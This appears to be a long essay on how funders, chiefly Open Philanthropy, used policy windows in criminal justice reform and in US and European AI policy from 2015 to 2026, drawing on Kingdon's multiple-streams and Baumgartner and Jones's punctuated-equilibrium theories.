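Karnofsky thought American criminal justice was ready for change because incarceration was historically high, crime had fallen, and states were short of money. Some conservatives had also begun to support shorter sentences, provided the public stayed safe, which gave reformers allies in both parties.

Sempere (2022), in *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy’s Bet On Criminal Justice Reform*, counted $199.6 million in Open Philanthropy grants for criminal justice reform between 2013 and 2021. Open Philanthropy hired Chloe Cockburn to lead the programme in 2015, and called its expansion into the field largely a bet on her. Choosing a capable person and letting her adapt was close to what Teles and Schmitt had recommended.

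Karnofsky's judgement holds up fairly well as a forecast of several favourable years. In December 2018 Congress passed the First Step Act, which shortened some federal sentences, with large majorities in both parties. Other donors arrived too. Inside Philanthropy's *Funding for Criminal Justice Reform* reports that foundations' commitments to the field rose from $110.6 million in 2012 to $682.2 million in 2020, then fell by half in one year. The exact figures are unreliable, but everyone the reporter consulted agreed that funding had dropped. One condition Karnofsky had relied on had also reversed by then, as US murders rose by almost 30% in 2020.

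It is much harder to say what Open Philanthropy's grants added, because the number of people in American prisons had been falling since about 2009, before the programme began, and reform had many supporters by 2018. In *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization*, Robinson and Berger (2021) wrote that the team had influenced the field's priorities, attracted other major donors and contributed to "some notable wins". They did not list the wins, and they were judging their own organisation's work.

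Sempere asked whether the money would have done more good elsewhere. He measured benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to one year in full health. He imagined a campaign costing $2 billion to $20 billion with a 1–10% chance of cutting the prison population by 25–75%, and assumed success would bring the reform forward by 5 to 50 years. He then estimated how bad a year in prison is and how much of the result would have happened anyway.

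His original average was $76,000 per QALY, but commenters pointed out a mistake in how he had calculated it. He had averaged the cost per QALY across many possible outcomes, which gives too much weight to the outcomes in which a campaign achieves very little. For example, if a $1,000 project has an equal chance of producing 1 QALY or 100, the average of the two costs per QALY is $505. But a funder who paid for many such projects would get 50.5 QALYs from each on average, at about $20 per QALY. Sempere added corrected figures:

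| Use of the money | Expected cost per QALY |
|---|---:|
| Malaria nets (Against Malaria Foundation) | $245 |
| Cash transfers to poor households (GiveDirectly) | $690 |
| Campaign to close the Rikers Island jail in New York | $837 |
| Nationwide criminal justice reform | $8,160 |

The correction puts an unusually good criminal justice campaign close to cash transfers in cost-effectiveness. Nationwide reform still costs about 33 times as much per QALY as malaria nets. These estimates depend heavily on Sempere's guesses, particularly about the chance of success. His main model also omits several factors, including the cost of imprisonment and any effect on crime.

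Open Philanthropy researched crime but published the results after it had committed to the cause. *Reasonable Doubt* (Roodman 2017) began a series on whether locking up more people reduces crime. According to Sempere, the review mostly concluded that at current levels it does not, because the extra crimes people commit after long sentences cancel out those that prison prevents. This supported the programme, but a different answer would have been awkward after years of grants. A funder that hurries to use a policy window may have to act before it knows whether the change is a good one.

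A supporter of the programme could fairly argue that an early estimate would understate the value of individual grants, because they were building a movement whose benefits would come later. Teles and Schmitt would probably have agreed. But Sempere's estimate for nationwide reform already allowed for a large success that arrived decades early.

Sempere was unsure why Open Philanthropy had entered the field. He considered several explanations, including that it wanted to learn about policy work, that it wanted to look less eccentric, and that its main donors' politics had influenced the choice. In a 2014 post, Karnofsky gave the reason that the issue looked unusually ready to change, though other motives may have contributed.

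In November 2021 Open Philanthropy turned the programme into an independent organisation, Just Impact, led by Cockburn. Open Philanthropy promised it about $50 million over three and a half years, and later gave the figure as $52 million. Robinson and Berger explained that GiveWell's top charities could use large amounts of money more cost-effectively than programmes for people in rich countries, a view that Open Philanthropy had first published in 2019. They did not say that the window had closed. Sempere thought Open Philanthropy should have acted sooner, and listed seven grants, together worth about $34 million, that it made in the months after the 2019 publication.

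Cockburn said in a 2020 interview that Open Philanthropy considered criminal justice grants about a quarter as valuable as donations to GiveWell's top charities, although her own estimate was higher. By Open Philanthropy's estimate, the grants would have needed to be four times as likely to succeed as it assumed to match those charities.

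## 2015–2022: AI policy capacity before wide public attention

Open Philanthropy took up criminal justice reform largely because American politics looked ready for it. But when it began funding work on AI risk in 2015, few politicians had any view on the subject, and Open Philanthropy's own leaders did not yet want governments to regulate AI. They funded people and research anyway, for reasons that only partly overlap with the theories of Kingdon and of Baumgartner and Jones.

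### The case for building a field

Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* set out the case for funding work on these risks in May 2016. He judged causes by their importance, their tractability, and how little attention others gave them, and he rated AI very high on importance. He thought there was at least a 10% chance that "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, would arrive within 20 years. Few people were working to reduce the risks, and the only other large private funder he knew of was Elon Musk.

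His main doubt was about tractability, because the technology might also be more than a century away and early work could easily turn out to be useless. But he thought foundations were well placed to support fields and institutions for many years while they grow. They grow so slowly that he considered even a 20-year horizon urgent. His forecast still left time to prepare. If transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and was equally likely to arrive in any of them, a group that took five years to build would be ready before it in three cases out of four.

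Karnofsky wanted the field to grow, but he thought regulation in 2016 would probably be unhelpful, since it might slow down useful systems that posed little danger, or drive research underground or abroad. He also worried that his own grants could lead to hasty rules, because people paid to study the misuse of AI would have an incentive to draw attention to it. Although he did not use Kingdon's term, he was afraid that a policy window would open too soon, whereas Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs wait for years in the hope that one will open.

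He saw this as a reason to fund careful policy analysis, because exaggerated press coverage had already made premature regulation a real possibility. He was willing to support an institution even if it advised governments to do nothing for the foreseeable future. The history of nuclear power partly supports his caution, as the agencies that Congress set up during a wave of enthusiasm promoted reactors for decades.

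In the first year Karnofsky planned to commit staff time more than money, because few groups were ready for a large grant. His team asked to speak with 35 AI researchers and spoke with 25. The team met fewer strong sceptics than expected, though a few likely sceptics declined to talk. Most of the researchers they spoke with had not thought much about the risks. The conversations were a reasonable check on the technical side of the case, but he could learn little from them about how legislators would react.

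In the talk *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017), the programme officer in charge, divided the risks into two kinds. Misalignment risks concern whether AI systems will reliably do what people want. Strategic risks concern how governments, companies and other powerful groups will respond to advanced AI. The governance grants dealt mostly with strategic risks.

### The grants

Muehlhauser, who ran the governance programme, listed 37 grants made between 2015 and 2020 that were at least partly about AI governance. He roughly estimated that 22 were almost entirely about it. Seventeen of the 37 were made in 2020, so the programme was growing well before ChatGPT. No entry mentions a bill, and eleven mention an individual researcher.

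The best-known grant gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years, or $11 million a year, to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank in Washington, in 2019. Estimates from about that time put all spending on AI risk at $9 million to $20 million. Muehlhauser's stated reason was that governments needed better training and advice, especially about technological competition between great powers. Grantees did not have to share his interest in transformative AI, as long as their work had a decent chance of making its outcome better.

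CSET also shows how policy capacity can reach government without legislation. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, moved to the White House in 2021 to work on technology and national security. The grant doesn't explain much of his career, though, because he had already run a research agency for the American intelligence services.

Muehlhauser gave the same reason for supporting the Wilson Center, another Washington think tank. Open Philanthropy first gave it $400,000 in 2018 for seminars on AI policy, then renewed and expanded its support in 2020. Such seminars are a cheap way to reach officials who will one day need to understand an AI bill, but it is hard to know whether what they learned affected any decision.

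The aim at GovAI was to research which policies would help and to train people. Open Philanthropy first funded the political scientist Allan Dafoe at Yale in 2017 and at Oxford in 2018, then funded GovAI, the centre he founded at Oxford, in 2020. A later two-year grant of about $2.5 million continued this support. Funding one researcher as he moved between institutions is close to Teles and Schmitt's advice to evaluate advocates instead of campaigns.

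The 2020 scholarships went further by funding people who did not yet have a record in the field. Muehlhauser wanted to find capable people who cared about the long-term effects of transformative AI and help them into useful careers. Open Philanthropy also supported 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, partly for its work on AI policy careers.

The timing of these grants had little to do with the legislative calendar. Muehlhauser explained that annual spending varied a great deal with how much time his staff had and especially with which funding opportunities they happened to find.

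### Sign uncertainty

Muehlhauser's main explanation for favouring research and people was sign uncertainty, or doubt about whether reaching a policy goal would do good or harm. Faster AI development, for example, might produce economic growth that makes politics less hostile, or might leave less time to develop safeguards.

He showed why this matters with two imaginary grants of $1 million each. One has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is:

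(0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 100) = 40 units

The other has the same chance of success, but also a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm:

(0.4 × 0) + (0.2 × −100) + (0.4 × 100) = 20 units

The risky grant is still twice as likely to do good as harm, but each expected unit now costs $50,000 instead of $25,000. A funder willing to pay up to $30,000 per unit would make the safe grant and refuse the risky one. Open Philanthropy practised "hits-based giving", which means accepting many failures for the sake of a few very large successes. Muehlhauser pointed out that this approach works much better when failed grants achieve nothing than when they do harm.

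The same numbers show why it can be worth paying for research before making a grant. Suppose the funder could reliably learn from a $200,000 study whether the risky grant would do harm. The funder would then make the grant only 80% of the time.

| | Expected spending | Expected benefit | Cost per unit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grant that cannot do harm | $1,000,000 | 40 | $25,000 |
| Grant that may do harm | $1,000,000 | 20 | $50,000 |
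| Grant that may do harm, after a reliable study | $1,000,000 | 40 | $25,000 |
| Grant that may do harm, after a study that detects half the harmful cases | $1,100,000 | 30 | about $36,700 |

Even the mediocre study would be worth its cost, and its results might also help with later decisions. Trained people have a similar advantage, because an analyst who learns that a policy is harmful can oppose it, which would be much harder for a campaign organisation set up to pass that policy.

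Sign uncertainty and Kingdon's theory are both reasons to spend early, but on different things. A funder following Kingdon would want finished proposals before a policy window opened, whereas a funder who does not know which proposals are good should hold back from most of them. In 2020 Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy had no concrete list of goals to pursue because its expectations were still changing, and he did not publish a list of policy ideas until 2023. This was poor preparation for a policy window but a sensible response to sign uncertainty, so sign uncertainty probably explains the grants better. If a funder waits, however, officials may ask for a bill when its grantees have only research questions.

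Muehlhauser had become fairly confident that more work on testing would help, meaning ways to be highly sure that an advanced AI system will behave as intended. Open Philanthropy funded Andrew Lohn's research on this and a report from WestExec, a consultancy with many former officials. Avril Haines, who co-wrote the report, became director of national intelligence about three months after it came out. Kingdon would have recognised the value of an incoming official already knowing the idea, but Muehlhauser did not mention the election as a reason for the grant.

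Funding capacity can still turn out to be good or bad on balance, because capable people and organisations can also do harm. The hardest case is Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, which Muehlhauser counted as partly about governance. Campos and Schiff describe the dispute in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. Critics argue that the money helped OpenAI succeed and so accelerated AI development. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some influence over OpenAI's approach to safety. Both sides could be partly right, and nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done without the grant.

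Campos and Schiff also describe how Lightcone Infrastructure, an organisation central to the field, closed one of its core programmes because it could not tell whether the programme had done more good than harm. Muehlhauser acknowledged that some uncertainty usually remained about whether even work he admired was good or bad on balance. His argument supports funding people and research over specific laws, but it does not justify funding every capable person who wants to work on AI.

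### What Nunn–Lugar illustrates

Muehlhauser opened his account of the grants with the Nunn–Lugar programme. The case fits Kingdon's three streams quite well, although Muehlhauser did not mention him.

The problem was that Soviet nuclear weapons, materials or experts might end up with terrorists or hostile states. The Soviet Union had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons, and over a million people worked at its nuclear facilities. Dick Cheney, then the US defence secretary, pointed out that if the Soviets kept control of 99% of about 25,000 weapons, 250 would still be outside their control.

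The policy stream contained the report by Ashton Carter's Harvard team and a similar plan that Nunn, Lugar and their staff were already developing. Very few think tank reports make their way into a bill as directly as this one did. After Carter briefed the two senators, he stayed to draft the legislation with three of their aides.

In the politics stream, Congress had been unwilling to send aid to a recent enemy. Nunn, a Democrat, later said that Lugar's standing among Republicans helped a great deal and that they built a consensus within three to four weeks. The senators and Carter acted as policy entrepreneurs, and the president of the Carnegie Corporation helped couple the streams by bringing them together. Kingdon thought politicians mostly bargain and leave persuasion by evidence to specialists, so Carter's briefing had a somewhat unusual effect on senators.

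Whether the case supports early funding depends on what counts as preparation. Carter's team wrote the report quickly, in response to the crisis of the Soviet Union's breakup as it was happening. But foundations had paid for arms control research since the 1980s, which helped produce people who could write such a report in time. A foundation that started looking for nuclear experts in the autumn of 1991 would have struggled to produce anything useful by November. Funders of arms control research in 1985 did not need to foresee the Soviet collapse for their money to be useful six years later.

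This makes Nunn–Lugar a better argument for funding people early than for drafting bills early. It is still modest evidence, because the American government had its own nuclear experts.

The comparison with AI is weaker on sign uncertainty, meaning doubt about whether a policy would do good or harm. In 1991 it was fairly clear that fewer loose warheads would be a good thing, and opponents mainly questioned the cost and whether the United States should help the Soviets at all. The programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads by 2013. A funder considering rules for advanced AI often has no goal it can be that sure of.

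In a footnote, Muehlhauser wrote that Nunn–Lugar was only an example of technology governance greatly reducing a catastrophic risk. He was not suggesting that AI risks resemble loose nuclear weapons, or that aggressive arms control for AI was urgent. He also did not claim that the case showed when a foundation should spend its money.

### Policy-process theory enters AI governance

A year before Muehlhauser's account, Perry and Uuk's *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process* (2019) explicitly applied Kingdon's framework to AI risk. Brandon Perry was an independent researcher, and Risto Uuk belonged to Effective Altruism Estonia, part of a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. They had no external funding for the essay. They thought researchers had written a fair amount about which AI policies governments should adopt but very little about how governments come to adopt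 them.

One of their examples was a proposal for a limited AI system that would monitor the world and stop anyone from building a superintelligence. Even a supporter would have to ask whether a legislature would pass it and whether the system would keep to its original purpose once it was adopted. For instance, an agency might gradually extend the surveillance to other purposes.

For the problem stream, Perry and Uuk suggested that advocates look for indicators, such as the pace of technical progress or the spread of autonomous weapons. Their example of a focusing event was AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol, which drew great attention to AI, especially in China. Such an event could also do harm if it led governments to think of AI as an arms race.

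For the politics stream, they advised suiting the proposal to the government in office. A nationalistic administration will probably reject a larger role for the United Nations, for example, but might accept an agreement with one other country to reduce the risk of accidents. In the policy stream, they expected most proposals to fail on cost, technical feasibility or public acceptance. They also thought few groups would form to demand action on AI risk, because the danger seemed remote and abstract.

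The claim that an issue needs a focusing event before the public will discuss it overstates the importance of such events. Kingdon thought a worsening indicator or complaints about an existing programme could also draw attention to a problem.

Perry and Uuk's best question was how many policy windows people working on AI risk would get. They pointed out that only governments can solve some problems, such as an arms race between states, so the number of windows limits what anyone can achieve. They did not estimate the number, but they suggested that people prepare by working on less extreme AI issues, where they could build a reputation and get to know decision-makers.

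Perry and Uuk meant their essay to start a discussion, and it consists largely of questions. They introduced multiple-streams theory to the field but did not test whether it fits AI policy. They left punctuated-equilibrium theory and the international side of AI governance for future research.

### How far AI funders used the theories

It matters whether funders borrowed from these theories or only reached similar conclusions. Weak evidence about policy windows weakens the case for a strategy based on Kingdon's theory, but a strategy based on sign uncertainty could be sound even if Kingdon was wrong.

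The best evidence that an AI funder borrowed from these theories comes from Karnofsky's writing. When he argued in 2016 for steady, long-term support, he noted that he had "written about this basic approach in the context of policy work". He was most likely referring to his 2013 posts, which drew on the interviews with Teles, Schmitt and Baumgartner. Punctuated-equilibrium research could plausibly have influenced AI grants this way, but only indirectly, since Baumgartner had only reinforced a view that Karnofsky credited to Teles and Schmitt. Karnofsky named neither theory in his 2016 argument, and he also thought the history of philanthropy offered plenty of precedents for the approach.

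Other parts of Open Philanthropy's strategy merely resemble the theories or the advice based on them. Berger and Oehlsen recall that Open Philanthropy gave grantees a lot of freedom and funded many who disagreed with one another about risks and remedies. This looks like the spreading of bets that Teles and Schmitt recommended, but any funder unsure which experts were right might do the same.

A clearer citation comes from a grantee, the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance in Geneva. In *Introducing the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance (SI)*, Stauffer and Seifert (2021) told potential donors that the institute was building capacity to find or create "rare windows of opportunity that require established networks to seize". In support, they cited *Stability and change in international policy-making* (Lundgren, Squatrito and Tallberg, 2017), which used punctuated-equilibrium theory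 to study the agendas of international organisations, and a review by Aviram and colleagues of research on policy entrepreneurs.

In the comments below the announcement, a reader asked whether past cases showed that new groups should build capacity before they recommend policies. Seifert replied that advocates with more contacts and better knowledge of institutions tend to do better, but that larger campaign budgets do not seem to help. Seifert would rush to use a sudden policy window only if a proposal was ready or the institute was already working directly with policymakers.

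Seifert expected most of the institute's impact to come 5 to 20 years later, but Stauffer and Seifert had given themselves only 24 months to show first signs of success. They planned to check whether policymakers used their training, which measures capacity rather than policy change. That is a reasonable compromise, but a good result after two years would be weak evidence that the institute could use a policy window in year ten.

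Several funders of AI work supported the institute. The EA Forum page *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance* reports that by July 2022 the institute had received $820,000 from the Future Fund, a charity backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It had also received more than $380,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Open Philanthropy recommended a further $1,461,194 over two years as part of its AI programme.

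These grants show that funders were willing to support a group that used the theories, but not that they did so for that reason. Open Philanthropy's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance General Support* mentions catastrophic risks and cooperation between governments, but not policy windows. The institute is also imperfect evidence about AI funding before 2022, because it began with catastrophic risks in general and, according to an updated EA Forum page, narrowed its focus to AI later.

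Other funders use similar language without citing its source. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, reports in *Effective Institutions Project AI Governance* a grantee's belief that the next few years are a "critical window of opportunity" for AI rules. Its *Reducing global catastrophic risks* describes supporting "proven policy entrepreneurs" in 2025. That is Kingdon's term, but it has been common in policy circles for so long that people can easily use it without having read him. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, has funded programmes that bring trained people into government, which a funder could do for many reasons.

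No published AI grant document from Open Philanthropy, Longview, Founders Pledge or the Survival and Flourishing Fund appears to name Kingdon. Staff may have discussed his work privately, and short grant announcements rarely cite academic theories. From the public record, Kingdon's influence on AI grants before 2022 can only be guessed at, although Baumgartner's is documented indirectly.

A funder could learn to prepare for a crisis without encountering multiple-streams theory, because the idea also has sources outside political science. The economist Milton Friedman argued that a crisis makes real change possible, and that what people then do depends on the ideas already available. *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change*, an essay for people concerned about AI safety, argues that most major policy changes come from advocates who use a crisis skilfully.

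Some people have since applied Kingdon's framework to AI safety, either to interpret past events or to give advice. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, gabsherm uses it to ask how researchers should communicate when a crisis opens a policy window, and finds very little existing work on the question. Such essays may influence future grants, but they are not evidence of what funders were thinking when they paid for CSET or the first scholarships.

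## 2022–2026: The windows that opened for AI policy

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by the following spring legislators who had never thought much about advanced AI were asking experts what to do about it. The people and institutions that funders had supported since 2015 finally had legislators' attention. The next four years are a small but useful test of whether AI policy gets one window or several.

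How many policy windows opened depends on the definition. A reasonable rule is to count one whenever something changed in the problem or politics stream and officials with the power to act then considered specific measures on advanced AI, whether or not they adopted any. The rule leaves room for judgement, and anyone applying it in 2026 already knows how most of the episodes ended.

### What officials thought before ChatGPT

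Federal agencies were writing about AI well before most of the public paid attention. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) used Kingdon's framework to analyse 63 documents from 2016 to 2020 that the US government had collected as its main statements on AI. He labelled more than 4,100 paragraphs by the problems, solutions and events they mentioned, then compared traditional concerns, such as growth and military rivalry, with social and ethical ones.

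Almost 96% of the focusing events were traditional ones, such as technical advances and AI victories at games. Forty documents mentioned at least one of these, while only ten mentioned a scandal, disaster or protest. Ethics came up in 57 of the 63 documents but dominated only 12, while innovation dominated 40. Officials often wanted the public to trust AI mainly so that they would use it.

Catastrophic risk rarely came up in the 63 documents Schiff studied. He dropped artificial general intelligence, roughly meaning AI as capable as a person in all areas, from his list of problems because it was mentioned less than once per document on average. Warnings from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk hardly appeared. Safety made the list, but agencies tended to treat it as routine engineering.

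Schiff suggested that many ethical proposals had failed two of Kingdon's tests for survival in the policy stream, because officials found them technically unworkable or too far from prevailing American values. He thought advocates with concrete solutions might still find a willing audience, since the policy window was "not yet closed". His evidence comes almost entirely from the executive branch, and he did all the labelling himself. He also defined focusing events much more loosely than Birkland did, so the 96% is partly a result of counting technical progress as an event.

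State legislatures were further along. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied four debates that ended in AI regulation in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Both parties often supported these laws because neither yet had a fixed position on AI. Advocates could also choose which policy area to attach a bill to, such as insurance or education, and avoid areas where the parties were already fighting. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping", which resembles venue shopping except that advocates choose a policy area instead of an institution.

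After 2022 these bipartisan openings narrowed, as AI became tied to older party disputes and lobbyists coordinated better. Only about 2% of invited legislators took the survey, and all four case studies ended in a law, so the research is better evidence of how cooperation worked than of how often it succeeded. It also complicates the usual advice to wait for public attention, because a modest AI law may have been easiest to pass when few people outside the legislature were following the issue.

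### Twelve ideas, none ready to use

ChatGPT changed the problem stream more than any report had. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In the politics stream, senators from both parties began to compete for a role. That autumn the Senate AI Working Group held nine "Insight Forums" on subjects from elections to copyright, including one on safeguarding against AI risks.

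The policy stream was less ready. Muehlhauser had written that it was hard to know which goals to pursue. Two years later, on 17 April 2023, his *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* listed some he now favoured (Muehlhauser, 2023). The opinions were his own, not Open Philanthropy's, and he explained that many people had been asking him for such ideas.

Four of the ideas would give the government more control over chips and models. It would restrict exports of the most capable models, require security features on advanced chips, track those chips and license large clusters of them, and license the development of the most advanced ("frontier") models. Four more would require developers to tighten information security, test their models for safety with some independent auditing, and report incidents, and would make them clearly liable for harm. The government would also fund research on AI safety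 and information security, and relax antitrust rules slightly so that companies could cooperate on both. Operators of large computing clusters would need a way to shut them down quickly.

As far as Muehlhauser knew, nobody had worked out any of the twelve in enough detail to implement immediately, though experts had started drafting most of them. He warned that any of them might prove harmful on closer study. He also said that the political landscape can shift quickly and unexpectedly, which is close to Kingdon's view, though he did not cite Kingdon.

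Kingdon lists the lack of a workable proposal among the reasons windows close, but AI policy did not lack one for long. Two days after Muehlhauser's post, Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, emailed several people at a network of policy groups a detailed plan for licensing AI. He said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. By that autumn, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed a licensing framework of their own. Congress did not pass it, so by then the main obstacle was probably political.

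### Fellows in the right offices

Funders were better prepared to supply staff than draft legislation. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published in October 2023, reported on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays the salaries of technology fellows in government and think tanks. Open Philanthropy effectively created it in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for the first group. It was describing the fellowship to applicants by that August, three months before ChatGPT came out.

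The Horizon fellowships were very well timed. The three senators who led the work on AI for Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Blumenthal's office and two important congressional committees also had AI fellows from the programme. At least two fellows attended the closed forum in September 2023. An office that decided to recruit an AI specialist only after ChatGPT's release would have had to compete with every other office doing the same.

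Critics quoted by Politico saw a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had funded OpenAI and its main donor had invested in Anthropic. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher, feared that licensing would entrench the leading companies. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, replied that rules for frontier models would put costs mainly on those companies. He said Open Philanthropy had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the programme did not pursue particular policies or select people for their views on long-term risk.

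These replies do not fully answer the complaint, since a funder can influence a debate just by paying for more people who understand one side of it. But the critics did not show that the fellows changed a law, and a spokesperson for one of the three senators said the senator's fellow had limited involvement in AI policy.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought the fellows would draw Congress away from present harms. He worried partly because he sensed that "we get one shot" before Congress stopped paying attention. People who fear catastrophe often make the same argument for their own priorities. Three years later, however, senators were again holding hearings on dangerous AI.

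### What the first opening produced

President Biden signed an executive order in October 2023 requiring developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. Within days of the order, Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models. These results came quickly, but none required a new law.

In Europe the decision window was already open. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and after ChatGPT appeared, legislators added rules for general-purpose models. The Act came into force in August 2024. That month, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the most expensive models guard against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

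Congress's attention to AI faded more gradually than Kingdon's metaphor of a launch window implies. The forums ended in late 2023, but Manhattan Institute's *A Playbook for AI Policy* records that Senator Mitt Romney and colleagues published a framework for extreme AI risks the following April. By the end of 2024, though, Congress had not passed a licensing law, and Donald Trump, who had promised to repeal Biden's order, was about to take office.

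### Leicht's case for asking for less

In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024), Anton Leicht, a doctoral researcher who also worked at the AI policy think tank KIRA, argued that the policy window was too small for what safety advocates attempted. He thought they had mostly failed or made gains they might lose. SB 1047 had failed, and Biden's executive order was at risk. Europe had passed a law, but doing so had used up goodwill and left the French government hostile to further safety measures. Britain was the exception, because the new Labour government had largely kept its predecessor's commitments.

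Leicht doubted that this effort had made a comprehensive safety law much more likely by, say, 2028. The effort had raised awareness, but he expected medium-sized accidents to do that anyway as AI improved. It had also produced organised, well-funded opponents.

He blamed this partly on advocates' attempts to regulate systems that did not exist yet. To justify strict rules, they had to describe dramatic dangers. They usually added careful qualifications, but busy officials remembered the dangers. Some officials became more worried about AI-designed pathogens than the evidence warranted, and safety advocates lost credibility when later evidence suggested that the current danger was limited. Such rules also require paperwork immediately, while any benefit comes years later and may go unnoticed if it consists of preventing a disaster.

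Alliances also caused trouble. European advocates who mainly wanted the rules on general-purpose models ended up defending the whole AI Act, including parts that industry and right-wing parties disliked. In California, support from the actors' union SAG-AFTRA made it easier to portray SB 1047 as an attempt to protect jobs from AI. When large AI companies supported testing requirements, critics accused safety advocates of helping those companies shut out rivals. Many opponents of SB 1047 kept campaigning even after its sponsors made large concessions. Leicht expected them to be more effective next time because they now knew one another and knew which arguments worked.

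He thought advocates should have concentrated on building, funding and protecting the safety institutes. A new institute usually meets less opposition than a new obligation. The institute's staff can gain expertise and credibility, and officials may listen to its recommendations when the next window opens. This fits Baumgartner and Jones's finding that agencies often outlast the attention that created them.

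Leicht conceded that his argument depends on another window opening. If advocates believed this was "the only shot", they had not acted too early and arguably should have gone further. He also acknowledged that his case is weaker if AI could suddenly become very dangerous without smaller accidents first.

Events since then only partly support Leicht. President Trump revoked Biden's order less than seven weeks after the article appeared. The US institute outlasted the order, but the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from the name. Leicht's claim about opponents is harder to judge. Industry donors later built a very large campaign fund, but AI companies had also become much richer, and the donors might have built the fund even without SB 1047.

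The strongest evidence against Leicht's pessimism comes from California. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing a broader bill by state senator Scott Wiener, Newsom signed Wiener's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The earlier defeat did not end the effort and may have helped it, because Newsom responded to it by appointing experts whose report shaped the new bill. But Wiener won by asking for less, as Leicht would have advised.

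### Levin's doubts about the Overton window

Some advocates justify radical proposals by saying they move the Overton window, making milder ones look reasonable. Trevor Levin, who works on AI policy, argued in 2024 that safety advocates relied too heavily on this picture. *tlevin's shortform* points out that a proposal can also make its supporters look foolish and discredit their other ideas. The theory allows for this, but the window metaphor makes it easy to forget that pushing for an idea can backfire.

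Levin preferred to think of a ratchet, in which a small law is hard to reverse and makes the next one a smaller request. His example was the reporting rule in Biden's executive order, which gave a government office the authority to collect information on frontier models and experience doing so. Officials could later expand that office, which is easier than creating a new one. Levin said he knew of little systematic evidence for either view.

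One commenter with long experience in Washington disagreed about small wins, arguing that Congress passes few bills and that those are usually either very ambitious or huge packages it has to pass. Another commenter had asked 20 to 40 policymakers what annoyed them in meetings. None complained about radical ideas; they disliked people who wasted their time or didn't understand how government works. However, policymakers who find an idea absurd may not agree to a meeting about it.

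Levin thought the disagreement depended on how much time was left only if people expected advanced AI within about three years. In that case, he would accept "a 2% shot" at a policy that might be enough. Advocates could instead seek a small law, then a larger one, then the full policy. If the chances of success were 50%, 40% and 30%, each assuming the previous step succeeded, they would have a 6% chance of getting the full policy, three times that of the direct attempt. But if there is more than a two-thirds chance that time runs out before the last step, the direct attempt is better. Even then, the small laws might do some good by themselves.

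Trump revoked the order within a year, undoing Levin's own example. Executive orders are a poor way to make policy hard to reverse because the next president can cancel them, whereas repealing SB 53 would take another act of the legislature. Supporters of bolder proposals have some evidence too. In *Overton window shift amnesia*, Elmore recalls that when she began organising PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, experts told her a pause was all but impossible. About three years later, people were discussing the idea much more seriously, though no government had adopted it.

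### 2025: a window for the other side

Anyone can use a policy window, including those who want fewer rules. In 2025 the politics stream changed with the new president, and the prevailing description of the problem changed too. R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) describes an "AI vibe shift", in which competition with China became the dominant concern and members of Congress fought over whether to restrain state regulation.

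Supporters of lighter rules had a proposal ready. In May the House passed a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. In July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump issued an executive order to challenge state laws instead. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* contrasts these efforts with public opinion, citing a May 2025 survey in which more than 70% of likely voters wanted state and federal regulators to have a role in AI policy. That support shows only that regulation was inside the Overton window.

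For safety advocates, the federal window was probably closed for most of that year. They still defeated the moratorium, with many allies who cared more about children, artists or states' rights, and they won laws in California and New York. Baumgartner and Jones would expect roughly this from a group that loses in one venue and tries another. A funder who decided in January 2025 that the only window had closed would have missed the chance to support both state laws.

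*How the AI safety community can counter safety washing*, written after the 2025 AI summit in Paris, argues that governments and companies were making token gestures towards safety, and that patient coalition-building would probably not be enough. It recommends that advocates prepare plans and capacity for a sudden change in opinion, most plausibly after an AI disaster.

### 2026: two models and a hack

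No disaster on that scale came first. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it could hack software. In June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public with safeguards. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, the head of CeSIA, a French think tank on AI safety, writes that Mythos made officials take cyberattacks more seriously, but that many asked whether it was just hype, and few went on to worry about losing control of AI.

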